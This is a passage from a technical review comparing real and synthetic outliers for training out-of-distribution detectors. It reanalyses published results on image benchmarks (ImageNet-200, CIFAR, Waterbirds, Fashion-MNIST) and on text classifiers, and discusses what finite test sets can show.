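But an ordinary network with the softmax score also beats OE on far novelty, so much of the apparent success of synthetic outliers there reflects the poor performance of real ones. Three other methods that trained on the same 800 classes did no better, with far scores between 82.1% and 88.9%. On near novelty, only one of those three beat the softmax score, by 0.3 points. The advantage of real outliers on near novelty is therefore small on this benchmark, and almost all of it comes from OE.

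The figures in the table come from two sources. Every row except Dream-OOD and SONA matches, to the hundredth of a point, the three-run averages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although the caption describes five trials per method. Dream-OOD isn't in that benchmark, so Yoon and colleagues presumably trained it themselves. If so, its results depend on how well the developers of a competing method set it up.

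### Subtracting the score

The three rows without outliers use the same training recipe and differ only in the score, and they show a trade-off between near and far novelty. Going from softmax to energy to nearest neighbours lowers the result on near novelty by 1.8 points and raises it on far novelty by 3.0 points. A method with a feature-based score will therefore look good at far novelty whether or not its outliers help.

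A fairer reading compares each method with the outlier-free detector that uses the same score.

| Method | Outlier-free counterpart | Change, near | Change, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | Softmax | +1.50 | −1.11 |
| VOS | Energy | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| NPOS | Nearest neighbour | −2.17 | +1.33 |
| Dream-OOD | Energy | −1.88 | +1.43 |
| SONA | Energy | +5.88 | +5.01 |

Some of these pairings are more certain than others. Yoon and colleagues state that SONA uses the energy score. NPOS trains a network without a final classification layer, so it has no logits and its score has to come from the feature vectors. Zhang and colleagues don't state the score for OE or VOS, so the table pairs OE with the score its inventors used and VOS with energy, which its loss is based on. Energy is a guess for Dream-OOD, but using softmax instead would give the same pattern (−2.72 and +2.16).

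VOS performs almost the same as the energy score alone, and both differences are within the variation between training runs. VOS does worse than OE on near novelty and better on far novelty. These gaps with OE therefore reflect the energy score rather than the synthetic outliers.

For NPOS, the choice of score explains about a third of the gap to OE on near novelty and more than half of the gap on far novelty. CIDER, another method in the benchmark, is a closer comparison than nearest neighbours on an ordinary network. Like NPOS, it trains the feature space without a classifier and packs each class tightly, but it uses no outliers. It scores 80.58% on near novelty and 90.66% on far novelty, each with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. NPOS scores 1.2 points lower than CIDER on near novelty, which could be chance, and 3.8 points higher on far novelty. NPOS helps with far novelty under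 either comparison, but the harm to near novelty is less certain.

The results therefore support a weaker version of the reversal. The photographs help a little on near novelty and hurt a little on far novelty, while NPOS and probably Dream-OOD do the opposite. These effects are no larger than those of some methods that need no outliers. Zhang and colleagues also tested data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered versions of its own images. With RegMixup, an augmentation that adds blends of pairs of training images, the softmax score reached 84.13% on near novelty, within a point of OE, and 90.81% on far novelty, better than OE. With an augmentation called AugMix and a score that discards most of the activity in a late layer, a network reached 82.87% near and 94.66% far, at least as good as NPOS in both groups.

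SONA is the exception. Its gains are several times larger than the others, and they appear in both groups.

### Does a shared source explain the near result?

The real outliers and SSB-hard both come from ImageNet, which might explain why OE does better on near novelty. Results on the individual test sets allow a rough check of this explanation.

| Test set | Softmax, no outliers | OE | Change with OE | SONA |
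|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.38% | 82.34% | +1.96 | 87.01% |
| NINCO (near) | 86.29% | 87.35% | +1.06 | 89.76% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 92.80% | 90.30% | −2.50 | 95.93% |
| Textures (far) | 88.36% | 87.76% | −0.60 | 95.41% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.24% | 89.01% | −0.23 | 96.28% |

OE's largest gain is on SSB-hard, as the explanation predicts. But it also gains on NINCO, so the shared source can't fully explain the gains unless NINCO resembles the training outliers for some other reason.

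On CIFAR, a network can separate ID images from training outliers by the general look of each collection. It can't do this on ImageNet-200, because the ID images and the training outliers both come from ImageNet and share the same look. SSB-hard images have that look too.

Resemblance between classes is a more plausible explanation. The 800 training classes and the 980 classes in SSB-hard do not overlap, but both come from the same catalogue, and many may be closely related, such as two breeds of dog or two kinds of boat. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on one may also make them on the other. Retraining OE without the training classes most closely related to SSB-hard would test this.

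It is harder to explain why the photographs hurt on far novelty. One possible explanation is that the ID images and the outliers look alike apart from the object, so training never teaches the network that an unusual style or texture is a sign of novelty. SONA's results are evidence against this. Its outliers keep the original backgrounds and so share even more with the ID images, yet it gains at least five points over the softmax score on every far test set except iNaturalist, where it gains three.

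The grouping has a smaller effect. On ImageNet, "near" means difficult for existing detectors, so any method that mostly preserves an existing detector's ranking will score lower in the near group than in the far one. That makes it risky to compare a method's near score with its far score, but it doesn't affect comparisons between methods within a group.

### SONA edits the object and keeps the rest

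Dream-OOD generates an image from random noise and a vector, so no part of the image has to match an ID photograph. SONA instead edits an ID photograph, using Stable Diffusion to replace the object while keeping as much of the surroundings as it can. Yoon and colleagues call the parts that identify the class "semantic" and everything else "nuisance".

The method first compresses an ID photograph into the generator's internal form and adds noise to it for a random number of steps between 1 and 50. It then removes the noise step by step, and at each step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with a class name c as its prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions, ψ(c), is large at positions where the name affects the picture and small elsewhere. SONA uses this difference to make two masks, S(c) and N(c). S(c) equals 1 at the positions with the largest absolute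 differences and 0 elsewhere, and N(c) equals 1 at the positions with the smallest.

Writing "old" for the photograph's own class and "new" for a class outside the ID set, the method adds a multiple of the following term to the prediction made without a prompt:

−S(old)·ψ(old) + N(old)·ψ(old) + S(new)·(1 − N(old))·ψ(new)

The first term moves the image away from the old class in the regions where that class is most visible. The second term preserves the surroundings, and the third adds the new class everywhere except in the original image's surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, a barn becomes an airliner. The names of the new classes came from the same 800 classes whose photographs OE used as outliers, so both methods had access to the same list of novel classes.

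Simply adding noise and removing it with a new prompt doesn't work as well. With little noise the original object comes back, so the network trains on ID images labelled as outliers, while a lot of noise changes the whole picture. Yoon and colleagues measured the change with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a separate pretrained network. The distance between an edited image and its source kept growing with the amount of noise when the guidance applied equally to the whole image, but barely changed with SONA's guidance. VOS and NPOS have no such measurement of closeness, though this one compares each outlier only with its own source and not with real novelties.

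The researchers made as many outliers as there were in-distribution training images. They paired each outlier with its source photograph and used the pairs in the training loss.

| Training loss | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| Plus the OE term on SONA outliers | 87.19% | 94.52% |
| Plus a mutual-information term | 88.38% | 95.87% |

The scores in the top row match the energy score's results in the main table, which confirms that energy is the right baseline for SONA. The OE term is the standard one, although the printed formula omits a logarithm, without which the term would be constant and have no effect. The added term reduces the mutual information between the features of an outlier and those of its source image, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Since the two images share most of their background, this plausibly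 discourages the network from encoding the background.

The mutual-information term accounts for about a fifth of SONA's total gain on near novelty and a quarter on far novelty. Without it, SONA still scores 2.4 points above OE on near novelty and 5.5 points above it on far novelty. That comparison is close to changing only the outliers and keeping the same loss, though the two methods probably compute their novelty scores differently. The term can't be applied as it stands to photographs from the web, because they weren't made from ID images, so one could fairly count it as part of the value of synthetic outliers.

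### Why SONA might beat photographs

SONA's guidance ablation is good evidence that the network isn't just detecting traces of the generator, because every version uses the same generator.

| How the image is edited | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance applied equally to the whole image | 82.85% | 91.19% |
| Old class removed | 83.74% | 93.42% |
| Old class removed, new class added anywhere | 82.57% | 93.89% |
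| Old class removed, new class added outside the surroundings | 84.56% | 94.21% |
| The same, with the surroundings held in place | 88.38% | 95.87% |

Training on outliers made by editing the whole image gives almost no improvement over training without outliers, even though those images also carry the generator's traces. Keeping the surroundings fixed adds 3.8 points on near novelty and 1.7 on far novelty. This supports Yoon and colleagues' explanation that a network can learn to distinguish photographs of new objects from ID images by their backgrounds, which usually differ too. When only the object is edited, the network has little besides the object to use.

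The comparison with OE is less secure because the OE figures come from another team's training runs. The paper doesn't report results for the 800 classes' photographs in SONA's own pipeline, with the same loss weight, schedule and energy score. Those results would be the most useful addition to the table. The difference in the number of outliers is unlikely to matter much, and it favours OE, which had about four times as many. SONA did not reduce classification accuracy, which was 86.6%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary network and 85.8% for OE.

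A later paper, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, gives an estimate of how much the training recipe alone can affect OE. In its supplement, the paper retrains OE from scratch on CIFAR-100 instead of following the OpenOOD v1.5 recipe. On the four far test sets that both papers use, OE's average AUROC is 86.7%, 5.3 points higher than the 81.4% in OpenOOD. The softmax baseline is 77.8% in both papers. SONA's lead over OE on ImageNet-200 is 3.5 points on near novelty and 6.9 on far novelty, so a better-trained OE might close much of that gap, at least if ImageNet-200 behaves like CIFAR-100.

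### Outliers made from the training images alone

SONA's generator was trained on a vast collection of outside photographs. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) applies a similar idea without a generator or outside outliers. Its method, ASCOOD, damages the object in an ID image and leaves the background mostly intact.

To find the object, ASCOOD calculates how the logit z of the correct class changes with each pixel of the image x, which gives the gradient G = ∂z/∂x. It keeps only the largest values of G, typically the top 10%, and adds a multiple of them to the image:

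x′ = x + αG

The largest values tend to lie on the object, so a big enough α destroys it. Moving along the gradient also raises the network's logit for the class that is no longer visible. The network would be confident about the resulting image for bad reasons, and training pushes its prediction towards a uniform distribution. On CIFAR, Regmi instead shuffles pixels within the image. ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to the same length to limit overconfidence.

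The supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports near and far results for 100 ImageNet classes, with SSB-hard as the near set and the same three far sets as before. The comparison does not include real outliers and gives only one figure per method, without a margin of error.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 79.2% | 87.2% |
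| RMDS, no outliers | 83.7% | 88.0% |
| VOS | 79.6% | 88.7% |
| NPOS | 80.2% | 95.9% |
| Dream-OOD, energy score | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| ASCOOD, energy score | 83.9% | 93.5% |

In both these results and the ImageNet-200 table, VOS is close to the energy score, and NPOS is strong on far novelty and mediocre on near. But on SSB-hard, Dream-OOD was 3.9 points below the energy score in the SONA paper and is 4.1 points above it here. The different networks and ID classes could explain this, as could this test's use of Dream-OOD's original set-up, so one table isn't enough evidence that Dream-OOD damages near detection.

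On the near-novelty benchmark SSB-hard, RMDS does almost as well as ASCOOD without using any outliers. RMDS scores an input by comparing its distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. On far novelty, ASCOOD is more than five points better than RMDS.

Comparing ASCOOD with real outliers on CIFAR-10 requires combining results from two papers. ASCOOD's near score with softmax is 93.0%, and its average over OpenOOD's four far sets is 97.4%. OE's scores in OpenOOD are 94.8% and 96.0%. The softmax baselines match for both near and far novelty, so the tests are probably the same. Real outliers again score higher on near novelty and synthetic outliers on far, but both gaps are under two points. OE's near score may also include the shortcut with Tiny ImageNet, which supplied its training outliers. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* leaves OE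 out of its near comparison for this reason.

ASCOOD's CIFAR-10 results may not be due to its synthetic outliers. LogitNorm, which rescales the logits in training and uses no outliers, reached 92.3% on near novelty and 96.7% on far, so rescaling alone may account for much of the gain. The kind of outlier also made little difference on CIFAR-10. ASCOOD averaged 98.3% over five far sets when the outliers were made by randomly shuffling pixels, and 98.1% when they were made by adding Gaussian noise to the images. On the harder CIFAR-100, shuffling the pixels that matter most to the class gave 91.4% and adding noise gave 88.3%, compared with 80.8% for the energy score.

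The far group also contains very different datasets. When OE was retrained on CIFAR-10 for the same supplement, its AUROC was 99.1% on house numbers, compared with 91.5% for the softmax score. On handwritten digits, it was 86.4%, compared with 92.6% for the softmax score. An average over the far group hides the fact that the same auxiliary photographs improved detection of house numbers but worsened detection of handwritten digits.

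### Near novelty in a stricter sense

Regmi also tested ASCOOD on novelties that are near by any definition. He trained classifiers on 90 aircraft types and 150 car models, and used the remaining 10 types and 46 models as the novel classes. ASCOOD had an AUROC of 89.8% on aircraft and 91.9% on cars, compared with 80.5% and 87.1% for the softmax score. For real outliers he used photographs of scenes, which a method called MixOE blends with the ID images. These outliers narrowed ASCOOD's lead on cars but not on aircraft. Scenes contain little information about what distinguishes one airliner from another, so they are a weak set of real outliers for this task, though perhaps a realistic one for someone with no spare aircraft photographs.

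The design of the outliers mattered for near novelty but hardly at all for far novelty. Adding and subtracting the gradient both damage the object, but subtracting it also lowers the logit for the original class, which makes the outlier easier to detect. Switching from addition to subtraction lowered AUROC from 89.8% to 83.6% on the novel aircraft and from 91.9% to 86.3% on the novel cars. Both versions scored about 99% or higher on unrelated photographs, so a benchmark with only far novelty would not have shown this difference.

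SONA and ASCOOD agree most clearly about backgrounds. ASCOOD's best evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset where water birds nearly always appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The novel images show water or land with no bird. An ordinary network with the softmax score reached 77.2% on them, and ASCOOD with the same score reached 90.8%. Changing to the ODIN score raised this to 97.5%, so the outliers account for about two thirds of the improvement and the change of score for the rest.

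On the same dataset, the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* varies the share of pixels shuffled to make each outlier. Shuffling only the 5% of pixels that matter most to the class gave an AUROC of 97.4%. Shuffling 30% gave 94.5%, and shuffling all of them, which leaves no background intact, gave 89.3%. Shuffling more pixels also lowered AUROC on unrelated photographs, from 97.1% to 91.5%. In this test, the outliers closest to the training images were the most useful for both kinds of novelty.

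## Tests on kinds of input the outlier set does not contain

House numbers and textures count as far novelty, but developers know in advance that their detectors will be tested on them. A detector in use also meets kinds of input that nobody listed, and the common view is that synthetic outliers will fail to prepare it for these. A fair test would train one detector on synthetic outliers and another on real ones, then test both on a kind of input that neither outlier set was designed to cover. Each experiment below covers only part of this, because none tests both sources of outliers on the same unanticipated kind of input.

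### Emojis, blobs and unfamiliar scenes

The emoji test by Hendrycks and colleagues is the best-known case of real outliers helping to detect inputs unlike them. They tested their house-number classifier on emojis and icons, excluding icons of numbers. Training with web photographs as outliers cut false alarms from 11.4% to 0.3% at the threshold that catches 95% of the emojis. Several other tests on odd inputs in the same paper had more mixed results. The scene and Tiny ImageNet classifiers used photographs from a larger version of ImageNet as outliers, and the other two classifiers used 80 Million Tiny Images.

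| Classifier | Test outliers | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 365 kinds of scene | Emojis | 82.7% | 99.9% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Computer-drawn blobs | 48.2% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random pixels at two extreme values | 62.0% | 65.1% |

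Training with photographs as outliers let the network detect emojis and blobs almost perfectly, although these look like nothing in a photograph, but it barely improved detection of unfamiliar scenes. If outliers only taught a network to recognize similar inputs, the photographs should have helped more with scenes than with emojis and blobs.

The random pixels don't fit this account, but noise is hard to detect partly because the usual maximum-softmax score misses some of what the network learned from the outliers. On another kind of noise, in which every pixel value follows a normal distribution, the Tiny ImageNet classifier reached only 76.5% with that score, but 97.1% with a score that compared all the class probabilities with a uniform distribution.

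The emojis may not have been an entirely new kind of input, because a web collection that large could well contain icons, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe searching it for them. They also ran their GAN comparison only on the CIFAR classifiers, so we can't tell from this paper how synthetic outliers would have done on emojis.

In a separate experiment, they gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network to reject. Detection of the hardest anomalies improved, while detection of noise and similar images got slightly worse. The paper gives no figures for either effect. They conclude that training on outliers close to the ID data isn't necessarily enough for detecting other kinds of anomaly. This result, obtained with real photographs, is some of the most direct support for the common view. Synthesizing outliers near the edge of the data puts a similar emphasis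 on hard cases, so it may carry the same risk.

### Learning one anomaly can hide another

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied that risk by training on a single kind of anomaly and testing on all the others. One of their datasets was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They treated tops as normal and trained on 6,000 of them, with 600 pictures from one other class as known anomalies. They set the threshold so that 5% of tops raised a false alarm, then measured recall, the share of anomalies caught, for each class.

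The comparison below uses two detectors. Deep SVDD trains only on normal images, mapping them close to a central point, and scores each input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD scores inputs the same way but also trains on known anomalies, pushing them away from the point. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

| Class | No anomalies | Trained on shirts | Trained on sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
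|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% (seen) | 11% | 69% (seen) |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% (seen) | 100% (seen) |

Training on shirts enabled the detector to catch pullovers and coats but made it miss most of the boots it had previously caught. The average detection rate over the eight unseen classes rose only from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would not have revealed this loss. Training on sneakers, which look very different from tops, did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes to the scoring function, which affect the detection of other anomalies unevenly.

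The harm also appeared in detecting attacks on mobile networks, where more is at stake. Deep SAD was trained with ordinary network signals as normal data and one narrowband attack as the known anomaly. It detected another narrowband attack that Deep SVDD had nearly always missed, but recall on wideband attacks fell from 99% to 50%, or to 38% when an obstacle blocked the signal. An operator who added the first recorded attack to the training set would have been less protected against attacks the system already caught.

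How much recall falls depends on the detector. An autoencoder, which scores an image by its reconstruction error, caught 98% of boots when trained without anomalies and still caught 90% when trained with shirts as anomalies. For trousers, the same change cut recall from 59% to 7%.

Every anomaly here was real, so the study can't show whether synthetic ones are worse. It does show that real data gives no protection when the set is narrow. It is also a concrete case of the one-dimensional example, in which outliers close to the data left the detector accepting inputs much farther away. However, in the experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, outliers made to lie near the ID data improved detection of house numbers. The difference may be because those outliers were made from a hundred varied classes, while shirts differ from tops in only a few ways. Mixing in sneakers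 supports this explanation, since it restored detection of boots and sandals, though trousers, which resemble neither training class, stayed at 5%.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives a visual example of the same bias. It trains a classifier on coloured digits using only blue anomalies, then edits anomalous images until the classifier labels them normal. The edits make sense for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggests that the classifier mostly learned to react to blue. According to the paper, outlier exposure is less prone to this bias.

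### Generated outliers, from noise to small photographs

Botschen and colleagues tested synthetic outliers on a deliberately wide range of inputs. Their outliers were about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator that they used in versions trained only on the ID data, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Before each image reached the classifier, they changed it to

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇E(x))

where E is the classifier's energy, which is low for familiar inputs. The step moves every colour value by the same small amount ε in the direction that lowers the energy, so the outlier looks more familiar to the classifier without looking more like a CIFAR photograph to a person. Training with the OE loss then pushes the confidence on it back down.

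The results are averages over eight test sets, including two kinds of noise, textures, and "fooling images" that people can't recognize but networks classify with confidence. All rows except the last use the energy score.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| BigGAN images | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| BigGAN images with random noise added | 96.6% | 91.1% |
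| BigGAN images with the energy-lowering step | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| None, ViM score | 95.1% | 90.1% |

Unmodified generated images helped, but less than switching to ViM, a score that combines features with logits and needs no outliers. With the energy-lowering step, the method beat ViM by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100.

Random noise produced most of the additional gain, about 7 of the 9 points on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets contain only noise, so some of this gain may come from making the training outliers more like the test data. Averaging over the other six sets would show whether it does.

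On CIFAR-100, Botschen and colleagues also arranged the test sets from far to near. All the training schemes did worse towards the near end, though the energy-lowering step made the decline less steep. The synthetic outliers came from a generator trained only on CIFAR-100, yet they worked best on inputs that looked least like those images, which goes against the common view. The ordering is odd, however, because it puts cropped images from a collection of scenes near the far end and resized images from the same collection near the opposite end. Nearness here evidently depends as much on how an image was prepared as on what it shows.

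Another test comes closer to using unexpected input, because an adversary altered the test outliers to make the classifier confident about them. With strong alterations, the detector trained on unmodified BigGAN images did worse than guessing on some test sets, while the detector trained with the energy-lowering step stayed well above guessing throughout. But the attack used the same one-step technique as the training, with a different target, so the training had in effect prepared that detector for it.

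The paper has no detector trained on real outliers, and Botschen and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

Under covariate shift, inputs look different from the training data but still belong to known classes, so the classifier should recognize them rather than reject them. Training on outliers can damage this ability, which none of the detection scores above measures.

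In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, using the 597 ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues had selected as training outliers for OpenOOD. Detection improved on most test sets but not on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs. When Regmi retrained OE on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on handwritten digits fell, so the failure doesn't seem to be a fluke of one training run. The emoji result, in which training on photographs helped a network reject drawings, therefore doesn't show that such training helps with every kind of input unlike photographs.

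Li and colleagues then measured classification accuracy under covariate shift. They used two other photograph collections with matching classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression. OE cut accuracy by more than 10%, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Part of this loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet, so the network was trained to give nearly even class probabilities to pictures that look like theirs. When the probabilities are nearly even, the wrong class can easily rank highest. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though, because those don't come from ImageNet.

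Outlier exposure does not always reduce accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch with web photographs as outliers, its error on ordinary test images fell from 5.16% to 4.26%. They did not report accuracy under covariate shift.

There is even less evidence for synthetic outliers. Botschen and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, but they didn't test corrupted images or images from other datasets. Repeating the experiment by Li and colleagues with generated outliers would take few resources, and the result is hard to predict. Training on outliers with a distinctive generated look might not change how the network treats real photographs, while training on outliers made by adding noise to ID images might make it unsure about any noisy image.

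Some tuning procedures even favour detectors that make this mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the OE term using validation outliers that included CIFAR images with speckle noise or inverted colours, and the VOS threshold experiment also relied on speckled photographs. A detector does well on such images by rejecting familiar objects in poor pictures, so these images are unsuitable for tuning if the classifier needs to keep working in fog.

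### Whether the detector measures the right thing

Li and colleagues think these failures occur because a classifier learns only the features that separate its known classes, which may not include those that distinguish a new class. They trained a classifier on cats, aeroplanes and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a score based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%. Detectors of this type measure whether the features are unusual, while those based on the logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

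Examples of the novel data would improve detection, but only for that kind of novelty. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues searched for the directions in feature space that best separated in-distribution images from a given test set. Using only those directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar ImageNet classes worsened detection of textures and wildlife.

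They argue that OE doesn't escape the problem because the network still has only ID classes as outputs. This part of their argument is less convincing because, by the density-ratio argument, OE does train the network on the right comparison for one particular set of outliers. It remains uncertain whether the result carries over to other sets of outliers.

One experiment suggests that a network trained with a small outlier set often won't detect kinds of input the set does not contain. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unseen" class that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. However, the experiment used only two outlier classes, while the smallest set that Hendrycks and colleagues tried had ten, so it is weak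 evidence about a broad collection or a varied synthetic set.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether their system should cope with changed inputs or flag them. They accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent the novelties that will occur, but say this is unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where each surprise is different.

A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), mostly agrees with this argument. It calls its own finding complementary because the finding concerns a fault in one benchmark, not in the task itself. The benchmark's supposedly novel images included a class the model had trained on, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A very poor score on "unexpected" inputs can therefore mean that the detector correctly recognized something familiar.

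### How far a finite test can go

Suppose a detector passes eight test sets, each containing a different kind of novelty chosen at random from the kinds it will meet. With 95% confidence, it could still fail on up to 31% of kinds, because a detector that fails that often has about a 5% chance (0.69⁸) of passing all eight. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 kinds without a failure. More images of the same eight kinds would only make the scores on those eight more precise.

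Ye and colleagues prove that, to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors to within ε, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among them. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. The guarantee assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the anomalies the detectors will face, and an unforeseen kind of input violates that assumption.

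Real test sets aren't a random sample of novelties either. Researchers use datasets they can download, and detectors that fail on the popular ones don't get published, so even the 31% figure is optimistic.

A test can still refute a general claim. The missed boots show that training on real anomalies doesn't always make a detector safer, and the handwritten digits show that a broad set of photographs doesn't help with every kind of input. No number of successful tests could prove that either kind of training always helps, which agrees with the proof by Fang and colleagues that no method works for every OOD distribution.

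Comparing real and synthetic outliers is more manageable, because it only requires testing both detectors on the same unfamiliar kinds of input. Researchers could take twenty or thirty kinds, such as emojis, X-rays, handwriting and sonar images, and let someone else choose among them after both detectors are final. They would have to search both the photograph collection and the generated images for each kind and remove any examples they found. The results should include performance on the worst kind as well as the average. Measuring classification accuracy on corrupted ID images would reveal a detector that does well by rejecting everything unusual.

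## Comparisons in text and in road scenes

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that classify whole images. Text and road scenes differ in ways that could favour either synthetic or real outliers. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, point out that changing a single word can alter a sentence's meaning unpredictably, so image methods that add a little noise to an example don't carry over to text. But a language model can write about a new topic on request. In a road scene, the novelty is usually one object in an otherwise familiar picture, so researchers have to place the training outliers inside ID images.

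### A language model imitates the test data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) compares training outliers written by a language model with the datasets they imitate. The in-distribution text came from Civil Comments and BeaverTails. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news websites, which the classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. BeaverTails contains prompts with responses. The researchers used its category for non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, and the classifier sorts the responses into harmful and harmless.

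The far-OOD texts were school maths problems (GSM8K) and basic Python programming tasks (MBPP). For Civil Comments, the near-OOD texts were movie reviews (SST-2) and statements about minority groups, some of them subtly toxic (ToxiGen). For BeaverTails, the near-OOD texts came from other categories of harm.

Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote the outliers. For maths, the researchers first asked it for ten varied questions, then used a second prompt to show it a few of them and ask for five more with worked solutions. For movie reviews, they used a single prompt to show it labelled reader comments and ask for five reviews with matching labels. They then removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, too long, or too short.

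The detector was Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to choose between the two ID classes and a third class for OOD text. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a similar number of texts from the original OOD dataset. The table gives the share of novel texts that each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of ID texts. The column for no outliers shows the best of four scores for a classifier trained only on ID text.

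| ID data | Novel texts | No outliers | Synthetic | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming tasks (far) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Movie reviews (near) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen statements (near) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (far) | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
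| BeaverTails | Programming tasks (far) | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

In all four cases, synthetic outliers matched the original data on far novelty and fell behind on near novelty. The AUROC gaps on near novelty were about two points for Civil Comments, but 10 and 12 points for BeaverTails. Measured by the share of novel texts accepted, the synthetic outliers gave 84% and 90% of the benefit of the original data on Civil Comments, and 50% and 62% on BeaverTails. The difference between far and near novelty is in the same direction as for VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD on ImageNet-200, and is the opposite of the common view.

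Abbas and colleagues say that synthetic data sometimes generalizes better than real data. In the table, the only such case is the BeaverTails test on maths problems, where the difference is 0.23 percentage points, or three problems out of 1,319. The advantage is clearer when each detector picks the most probable of its three classes. The detector trained on synthetic text then recognized 1,317 of the 1,319 maths problems and 499 of 500 programming tasks, while the one trained on original data recognized 1,305 and 469. The original programming dataset had only 374 training examples, which may have contributed to the gap on programming tasks.

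They also say that more diverse training data can narrow the gap between detectors trained on synthetic data and those trained on original data. They trained one detector on imitations of ToxiGen, another on imitations of ToxiGen and the maths problems, and a third on imitations of those two and the programming tasks. The gap shrank with each addition. But each addition also covered one more of the test sets, so the gap may have shrunk because the detector had trained on the right kind of text, rather than because the data was more diverse. The best evidence of transfer is that the detector trained on imitation ToxiGen and maths texts accepted none of the programming tasks, although it hadn't trained on any. However, maths problems are much more like programming tasks than news comments are.

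The main limitation is that the prompts describe the test data. The ToxiGen prompt, for instance, asks for implicitly toxic texts about minority groups and lists the groups. Both detectors were therefore trained on the kind of outlier used to test them, one with text generated from a description and the other with original examples. Abbas and colleagues call the detector trained on original data an ideal that developers can't normally reach, but their synthetic detector also requires knowing what kind of outlier to expect. The experiment shows that a good description can often replace a dataset. It doesn't compare synthetic text with a general collection of real text, which a developer who didn't know the test outliers would use. In the ToxiGen comparison, the "original" data also came from a language model.

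A smaller generator did somewhat worse on near novelty. When Llama 3 8B generated the outliers, the Civil Comments detector accepted 13.6% of movie reviews instead of 10.2%, and 18.8% of ToxiGen statements instead of 12.7%. It still accepted no maths problems.

The researchers also applied the method to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training on human preferences. The one they chose picked the better answer 98% of the time for ordinary chat but only 58% of the time for maths and code, so it would help to know when its scores are unreliable. A small classifier on top of the model distinguished the two kinds of text with 94.8% accuracy when trained on synthetic outliers and 95.2% when trained on original ones.

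### Examples of classes the model was not told about

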